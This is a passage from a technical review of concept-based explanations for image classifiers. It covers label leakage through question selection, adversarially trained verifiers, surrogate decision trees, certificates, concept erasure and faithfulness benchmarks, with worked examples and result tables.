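The flycatcher code does not meet the first condition. If we could change a flycatcher's back from buff to grey without changing its belly, the recorded answer about the belly would change from 0.83 to 0.84. Marconato and colleagues accordingly argue that alignment rules out leakage.

They also argue that the first condition, disentanglement, is not enough for alignment. Suppose a score for how yellow the belly is gives 0.2 for a white belly, 0.9 for a pale yellow one and 0.4 for a bright yellow one. This score depends only on the belly, but a reader would misinterpret it.

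The conditions concern forced changes, so an answer that carries only what its question asks can still help predict the label. A question about yellow bellies is useful because they are more common in some species than in others. The conditions are hard to check on real data. It is easy to change one property at a time in artificial images, but hardly possible in a medical scan.

### Messages in the choice of question

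A selector that can see the animal can signal the label through its choice of question, even if every recorded answer is true. The penguin and the snake get the same answers to all three animal questions. Suppose the selector asks only "Flies?" about the penguin and only "Four-legged?" about the snake. Both answers are "no", but a classifier that has learned the code labels both animals correctly from which question was asked.

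The history-only rule prevents this, because both animals then get the same questions.

The uncertainty-aware methods for medical images partly reopen this channel, because their querier receives information about which answers are doubtful before it chooses any questions, and the doubts may differ between diagnoses. On Derm7pt, the revised method was right 90.4% of the time with about 24 answers, compared with 81.2% for the usual method with all 38. The gain could come from avoiding wrong answers or from information carried by the choice of questions, and these figures don't separate the two. The strict history-only rule in *ReCAP* closes the channel by withholding these doubts from the querier.

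### Testing a selector with an adversary

In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) let the selector see everything and use an adversary to discourage misleading selections. For photographs, CLIP first scores how well each of 10,000 short phrases matches the image. The selector sees all the scores and passes 32 of them to a second network, the verifier, which must name the class or abstain. There are about 2³⁰⁷ ways to choose 32 phrases, far more than would be needed to encode one of 1,000 classes.

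During training, an adversary also picks 32 of the same image's scores, trying to make the verifier choose a wrong class. The verifier doesn't know which of the two made the selection. It is trained to minimise

(1 − γ) × loss on the selector's choice + γ × loss on the adversary's choice,

where abstaining counts as a success against the adversary. The adversary takes part only in training and testing, not when the system is in use.

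For the penguin and the snake, the adversary would ask "Flies?" about the snake, and a verifier that had learned the code would call the snake a bird. To avoid this, the verifier has to abstain on "Flies? no", but then it can no longer identify the penguin. Since the two animals have the same answer to every question, no verifier can always name the right class from the selector's choice and also never be misled by the adversary.

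Turan and colleagues therefore report both accuracy, which they call completeness, and soundness. Completeness is how often the verifier names the right class from the selector's choice. Soundness is how often the adversary fails to make the verifier name a wrong class. The last column comes from separate runs with γ = 0, where the verifier learned only from the selector.

| Images | Accuracy | Soundness | Soundness with γ = 0 |
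|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.3% | 99.99% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 67.0% | 99.94% | 10.4% |
| COCOLogic | 75.4% | 97.9% | 51.8% |

Without adversarial training, the adversary could make the verifier name the wrong class for about nine in ten ImageNet photographs. This shows that accuracy with a helpful selector is weak evidence that the selected concepts support the label. It doesn't prove that the selector was using a code, since an unlucky selection of genuine evidence can also mislead the verifier. Adversarial training fixed this vulnerability with almost no loss of accuracy.

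Soundness is also uninformative on its own, because a verifier that always abstains is perfectly sound. An earlier version of the method, which selects pixels instead of concepts, had a soundness of 96.3% on CIFAR-100 but an accuracy of only 15.3%.

Turan and colleagues compare against a history-only strategy, Information Pursuit, which they report reached about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after seven questions about image patches. They note that the comparison is not controlled, since the two methods use different features.

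### What the guarantee leaves out

The theory behind the method, which Wäldchen and colleagues developed in 2024, concerns the precision of a selection. For a given class, this is the probability that another input with the same values for the selected concepts is on the same side of the line between that class and all the others. If e is the verifier's error rate with the selector and s is the rate at which the adversary succeeds, then

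average precision ≥ 1 − e − rs / (1 − e + rs/B).

B measures how unequal the two sides are in size. The factor r is κ/α, where α is the adversary's success relative to the selector's. κ is large when the selected concepts can be concentrated in a few inputs on one side and spread over many on the other. A selector can then score well with uninformative concepts.

With e = 5%, s = 1% and B = 1, the bound guarantees a precision of 94% if r is 1, but only 44% if r is 100. In general, κ and α can't be estimated from data, so Turan and colleagues don't calculate the bound for their experiments and treat the theory as motivation. The measured soundness applies only to the adversary they trained, and a stronger one might find selections that mislead the verifier. The bound also covers one class at a time, not the final choice among all of them.

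CLIP's scores are also so finely graded that two photographs almost never agree on all 32 selected values. In any sample, nearly every selection would therefore be unique to its photograph, and its precision would look perfect whichever concepts the selector had picked. The adversary can't expose this kind of leakage either, because it can choose which scores to reveal but can't change them. If the "yellow belly" score itself encodes the species, it still does so when the adversary reveals it.

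The guarantee also takes the concepts as given and isn't causal. In one set of artificial scenes, an irrelevant feature such as a grey cube was paired with a particular class in every training image. Accuracy was 99.4% on images with this shortcut and 94.2% on images without it, slightly below the 95.0% of an ordinary concept bottleneck model with a nonlinear second stage. The adversary could not show that the grey cube was irrelevant, because it did indicate the class in the training data. When 5% of the training images lacked the shortcut, accuracy on images without it rose to 98.9%, compared with 96.1% for the ordinary model.

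## Can questions explain a classifier that does not use them?

Suppose an organisation already runs a neural network and wants a list of questions and answers that explains its decisions. The answers must now predict the network's output instead of the true label, so f(X), the label that the network gives to the input X, takes the place of Y in the earlier conditions. Since the input determines this output, the uncertainty that remains after the answers,

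H(f(X) | answers),

is entirely due to the questions. The network's mistakes also become part of what the answers must predict. If the network calls a kingbird a flycatcher, a list that arrives at "kingbird" is right about the bird but wrong about the network.

### A watermark on one photograph in ten

Suppose the network classifies photographs of 200 equally common bird species, and correct answers to the 312 questions always determine the species. One photographer watermarks all her pictures, and those in the training data show only great crested flycatchers. The network has learned to output "great crested flycatcher" for every watermarked picture, and it identifies every other photograph correctly. After training, she photographs all 200 species equally often, and her pictures make up 10% of the network's inputs.

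The answers to the questions still predict the true label perfectly. But that label differs from the network's output on the 10% × 199/200 = 9.95% of photographs that have the watermark and show a species other than the flycatcher. No rule based on these answers can match the network on more than 90.05% of photographs, because photographs with the same answers can get different outputs. For example, nine in ten kingbird photographs get the output "kingbird" and one in ten gets "flycatcher". Given the answers, an average of 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the output remains. Adding the question "Is there a watermark?" would bring agreement to 100%.

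The list fails to match the network on exactly the 9.95% of photographs that the network gets wrong, so it reproduces none of the network's mistakes. The overall figure of 90% does not show this. *NN2Rules* (2022), which extracts lists of rules from neural networks, measures fidelity separately on the inputs that the network gets wrong, because people often use explanations to find out why a model fails.

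### Surrogate trees

The oldest general method is to train a decision tree on the network's outputs. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced an algorithm called TREPAN that does this without any access to the inside of the network. The network first labels its own training examples. At each fork, the program also generates artificial inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far, and the network labels those too. Every fork therefore rests on at least 1,000 labelled inputs, whereas ordinary tree learning runs short of examples a few levels down. The program always extends the tree at the point where

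(share of inputs that arrive there) × (1 − fidelity there)

is largest, since that is where another fork could do most to improve the match.

They tested the method on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising two kinds of DNA sequence, and working out politicians' parties from their votes. The ordinary tree in the table learned from the true labels.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Ordinary tree's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Surrogate's fidelity | Network's mistakes reproduced |
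|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

The last column can be calculated from the others if each task has two labels, because the tree and the network then disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The share of inputs on which both are wrong is therefore half of (network's errors + tree's errors − disagreements). The promoter tree and network are both wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3)/2 = 3.75% of inputs, which is 40% of the network's mistakes. The promoter tree matched the true label more often than it matched the network. Craven and Shavlik describe their trees as close approximations, which is fair for heart disease and votes, but the description would mislead someone who wants to know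 why the promoter network fails.

The trees are also more complex than their number of forks suggests, because a fork can combine several yes/no questions, such as by asking whether at least two of three conditions hold. The trees had 9 to 12 forks on average, but those forks mentioned 21 to 36 features. *Concept Tree* (2019) tries to make such forks easier to read by grouping related variables into concepts. TREPAN can also add forks for combinations of features that never occur, because it draws each feature of an artificial input separately.

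*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) also uses the network to label additional inputs, and chooses them in a way that reduces overfitting in large trees. In predicting the fuel consumption of cars, the mean squared difference between its tree and the network was 2.37, compared with 2.59 for a tree built by an ordinary learning algorithm. The network's mean squared error was 13.77, so both trees were much closer to the network than the network was to the true values.

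### A few answers that fix one decision

Some networks are too complicated for any tree of manageable size to represent. But explaining a single decision requires only a set of answers sufficient to determine it, not the whole tree. *Proofs as Explanations* (2025) traces this idea from surrogate trees, where the set is one path, to the "anchors" of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), who searched for such sets directly.

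Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, call the set a certificate. A set C of at most k questions is a certificate for the input x with error ε if

P( f(X′) ≠ f(x) | X′ has the same answers as x to every question in C ) ≤ ε,

where X′ is another input drawn at random. Allowing a small error can make the certificate much shorter. There are classifiers for which one answer fixes a decision with 1% error, while removing that last 1% requires every answer.

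Under this definition, the problem with the watermark shows up as a high error. For a kingbird without a watermark, answers that identify the species form a certificate with an error of 10%. For a watermarked kingbird, the classifier outputs "flycatcher", but 90% of photographs with the same answers get a different output. The best set of answers narrows the species only to kingbird or flycatcher, and its error is still 45%. Anyone who checked the certificate's error would know that the questions can't explain this decision.

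Like Information Pursuit, the algorithm in the paper follows one branch of a tree without building the rest, but it chooses questions differently. It estimates how often the output changes when each answer is redrawn at random with a small probability p. It then picks the question whose answer, once fixed, reduces that rate the most. Suppose the output is the exclusive-or of two fair bits and p is 0.1. Fixing either bit lowers the rate from 9.5% to 5%, while fixing an irrelevant bit leaves it unchanged. So the algorithm picks one of the two bits first, although neither has any information gain on its own. The greedy search for anchors can fail here and include every irrelevant feature.

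An existing classifier helps this method because the program can change a few answers and run the classifier again, which a fixed collection of labelled examples doesn't allow.

Blanc and colleagues prove that, for all but a fraction δ of inputs, the algorithm finds a certificate with error at most ε. The certificate's size is at most a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the average size of the smallest error-free certificates. But with ε and δ both at 0.1, the exponents in the proof allow about 10⁵⁷ questions, ignoring constant factors, even if one answer is enough for every decision. The proof also assumes that all combinations of answers are equally likely, which is far from true of birds. The result is useful mainly because it shows that the certificate's size needn't grow with the number of available questions.

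The method also assumes that the answers are the classifier's input. Changing "yellow belly" to "no" in a photograph requires changing pixels, and recent methods address this problem in different ways.

### Erasing concepts inside the network

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) edit the values in a late layer of the network. They get a direction for each concept from CLIP's text encoder and learn linear maps between CLIP's space and the network's layer. To erase a concept, they map the layer's values into CLIP's space, remove the concept there, map the result back, and run the rest of the network.

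They define two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the label when the program erases every other concept in the vocabulary. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the label. Both kinds of set must be minimal, meaning no smaller set inside them has the same effect. For one group of ship photographs, "harbour" alone was an abductive explanation.

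Checking a set fully would mean trying every combination of the remaining concepts. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the label away from the original one, so a single run is enough. They report evidence for this assumption, but it fails for the disease indicated by either of two markings alone but not by both together. The classifier outputs "healthy" for a patient with both markings, and still does after both are erased. From that single run, one would conclude that no concept is needed, even though restoring just one marking would change the output to "disease".

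The experiments covered five classifiers, two image collections and vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. One search found an average of 548 abductive explanations for each correctly classified photograph of a car, and 10,234 for each satellite image of a lake that the network mistook for pasture. An explanation shown to a user is therefore one of many that pass the same test.

Most of those explanations apply to only a few images. In each of the four image groups the paper analyses most closely, at least one erasure method produced five or fewer explanations that together covered every image. Explanations with one or two concepts generally covered more images than longer ones. These results exclude images whose label changed only because the program converted the layer's values back and forth.

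Some of the most widely applicable explanations make little sense. For CLIP itself, "fairy" alone and "coal" alone were each enough for the label "annual crop", and one explanation for "ship" combined boat, sausage, wreck and sea. Canizales and colleagues treat such cases as signs that a model relies on irrelevant concepts. But the direction named "sausage" may be misnamed and respond to something else, in which case the model may not be relying on an irrelevant concept.

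An explanation can also mislead when the vocabulary lacks a concept that the classifier uses. The erasure method the paper introduces removes only what lies along the directions in the vocabulary, and the rest of the network still receives everything else. "Harbour is enough" therefore means harbour together with whatever the vocabulary can't express. If a watermark alone decided the label and had no direction in the vocabulary, the label would survive the erasure of every concept, and the explanation would be the empty set, which is a clear warning. But if the watermark decided the label only in combination with a named concept, the explanation would list the named concept and give no sign that anything was missing.

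### Removing concepts from the photograph

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, edit the photograph itself, so their method needs no access to the network's layers. A language model that accepts images, Gemma 3, lists concepts in the photograph. The segmentation model SAM 3 marks the pixels that belong to each one, and a third model, LaMa, fills the area with plausible background. The program then measures

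effect of a concept = score for the original label − score for the same label after the removal.

In the watermark example, this method could reveal that the classifier relies on the watermark, which 312 questions about birds cannot. If Gemma 3 listed the watermark, removing it from a kingbird photograph would change the output from "flycatcher" to "kingbird". The concepts don't come from a fixed list, so nobody needs to have thought of watermarks in advance. But the method can only test things that occupy a region of the image. Removing the belly, like highlighting it in a heat map, doesn't show which of its properties mattered.

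Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM on 15,380 images for each of three networks. CE-FAM locates concepts using the network's internal values. OCCAM found at least one usable concept in 99.6% of images, and CE-FAM did in 82.0%. The table shows how much confidence the network lost in its original label.

| Network | Average drop, CE-FAM | Average drop, OCCAM | Largest drop per image, CE-FAM | Largest drop per image, OCCAM |
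|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.2% | 47.2% | 84.1% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 87.8% | 95.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.2% | 49.7% | 87.0% | 96.2% |

These drops are hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't adjust for how much of the image each method removed. In the paper's example, the concepts for a photograph of a macaw are eye, beak, feathers and macaw. Removing the macaw will obviously reduce confidence in "macaw", and the drop explains no more than a question that names the class would.

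A separate test on models that match images with text did adjust for size when ranking the concepts. Removing the least influential of the top three concepts reduced one CLIP model's accuracy from 69% to 23%, and removing all three reduced it to 7%. The accuracy of SigLIP, a similar model, fell from 78% to 29% and then to 14%. Russo and colleagues suggest that SigLIP relies on more of the image, which is plausible, though it also lost most of its accuracy after the first removal.

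To check that visible traces of editing hadn't caused the drops, they compared the edited images with the originals using a standard measure of the difference between two collections of images. The difference was very small, so widespread damage is unlikely. But the measure compares whole collections, so we can't tell from it whether each edit removed its concept and nothing else.

### How unfaithful are concept explanations?

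*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) argued that deletion is a poor test of faithfulness in general. It is unclear what deleting a concept means, since setting its value to zero may leave traces or disturb other concepts. The edited input may also be unlike anything the network was trained on, and the network can behave erratically on such inputs. OCCAM reduces the second problem by filling in the background realistically, but how much depends on the quality of the filling.

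Their alternative is to compute the output from the explanation in the simplest possible way and compare it with the network's. Many methods present an explanation as a few concepts per class, each with a score for the image and a weight for its importance. Kumar and Ahuja's surrogate, SURF, multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

predicted score for a class = Σ over its concepts of weight × concept score.

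The surrogate has nothing to train, so it can't compensate for a bad explanation. Earlier tests often put a trained network or a reconstruction step between the concepts and the output, and a person reading the explanation has neither.

Error is measured in both the class scores and the probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

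A test of the measures themselves compared a perfect explanation, made from the classifier's own last layer, with randomised versions of it. SURF gave the perfect explanation an error of zero. The probability error rose to 0.862 when the weights were random and to 0.883 when the concepts were random too. An earlier measure that ignores the weights still gave a perfect score when they were random. Another, which trains a small network as in the completeness score, did worse. In one version, the label it predicted matched the classifier's for 9% of images with the perfect explanation and 97.6% with the random one.

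Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that discover concepts without human labels. They used five concepts per class and a ResNet-50 network that sorts photographs into about a hundred kinds of object. C-SHAP is the method Yeh and colleagues introduced with the completeness score. SAE stands for sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each input with a few active features.

| Method | Same label as the network | Probability error | Rank correlation of class scores |
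|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 0.002 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.068 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.093 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 0.149 |
| SAE | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.366 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, but this depends on whether an explanation is supposed to reproduce the network's probabilities or only its label. Even the best method puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes on average, while four of the seven methods match the network's label at least 98.9% of the time. The low rank correlations suggest that the scores are not simply too large or too small overall, but these correlations also depend on the order of dozens of classes to which the network assigns very low probabilities.

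However, high label agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. In the randomisation test, SURF still matched the network's label 97.5% of the time when it had the right concepts but random weights. That explanation would have passed a test of label agreement alone, even though its account of what matters most was random.

Results on other tasks were mixed. On a network that detects attributes of faces, the explanations matched between 20% and 97% of its outputs, and only three of the six methods tested did clearly better than chance. On a network that estimates age, the sparse autoencoder's explanations were off by 3.7 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6.

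Adding concepts didn't reliably help either. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when there were few concepts. HU-MCD's developers had claimed an advantage over MCD based on a deletion test.

SURF applies only to the last layer, where the network computes a weighted sum. It also does not measure whether anyone can understand the concepts, since the perfect explanation in the randomisation test is the network's own weights.

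The concepts in this benchmark have numerical scores. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of limiting each concept to "present" or "absent". They fitted explanations with 16 concepts to three versions of a scene-classification network and measured the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the network's.

| Task | Numerical values | Yes/no values |
|---|---|---|
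| Indoor or outdoor | 0.93 | 4.20 |
| 16 groups of scenes | 1.26 | 2.95 |
| Individual scenes | 2.20 | 4.12 |

The gap was two to four and a half times as large with yes/no values as with numerical ones. The yes/no values came from human annotations and the numerical ones from the network's own features, so the numerical explanations may also have benefited from leakage. Either way, a list of yes/no answers will probably match an existing network less closely than the published figures for numerical concepts suggest.

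### Two networks with the same outputs

Even if an explanation agrees with a network on every input, that agreement doesn't show how the network computes its outputs. For example, suppose two tiny networks take only one input, whether an animal is furry, and copy it to two internal values, A and B. The first outputs A, and the second outputs "yes" if A or B is "yes". Because A and B always equal the input, the two networks give the same output for every input.

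A list containing the question "Furry?" agrees perfectly with both networks. Adding the claim "and the network reads the answer from A alone" does not change this agreement, but the claim is true only of the first network. Comparing inputs with outputs cannot distinguish the two networks, however many inputs we test. We have to intervene inside them, for example by forcing A to "no" for a furry animal. This changes the first network's output to "no", while the second's stays "yes".

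*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the second network to show that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. The explanations "it uses A", "it uses B" and "it uses both" all reproduce the network's outputs. The first two are equally simple and simpler than the third, but each leaves out half of the mechanism. Forcing single values reveals the right explanation here, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the possible explanations.

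The same redundancy can cause methods that remove one concept at a time to miss relevant concepts. In the second network, erasing A alone or B alone doesn't change the output, so both would appear irrelevant. Testing sets of concepts, as Canizales and colleagues do, avoids this mistake because it shows that keeping either value preserves the output, which can change only if both are erased.

The watermark network is a less extreme case. Testing it on photographs of other species with the watermark would show that the network doesn't rely on bird attributes alone. This wouldn't require looking inside the network, but someone would have to think to collect those photographs.

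Inspecting a network's internal values can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. In one of the paper's experiments, simple classifiers used BERT's internal values to distinguish positive from negative film reviews. They did better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than classifiers using the same layer in copies of BERT with random weights. Being able to read a concept from a network's values is therefore poor evidence that the network learned the concept, let alone that it uses it.

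### When agreement is enough

One reply is that an explanation often does not need to be faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose, and that researchers should state which questions an explanation has to answer.

For some purposes, only the outputs matter. A lender that wants to know how many applications its network will refuse next month needs only a list that agrees with the network on applications like next month's. The same is true of an auditor checking whether past decisions followed a written policy. A clinic that plans to replace its network with a readable list doesn't even need the two to agree, because the list only has to make good decisions, and copying the network's mistakes would make it worse.

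Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that developers debugging a model need explanations that match all its scores, while matching the predicted label may be enough for users who want to understand one prediction. Matching the label seems insufficient even for those users. Users of the bird network would get a list about a flycatcher's belly and back, although the network had recognised the bird by the watermark.

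A rejected applicant who asks what would have changed the decision is in between. The answer still concerns only inputs and outputs, but the relevant inputs are altered versions of one application. High average agreement on ordinary applications doesn't guarantee agreement on those, so the lender would have to run them through the network.

Behavioural faithfulness is not enough for someone who wants to change the network. For example, a developer might be told that the network that outputs "yes" if A or B is "yes" uses only A, then disable A and find that the outputs stay the same.
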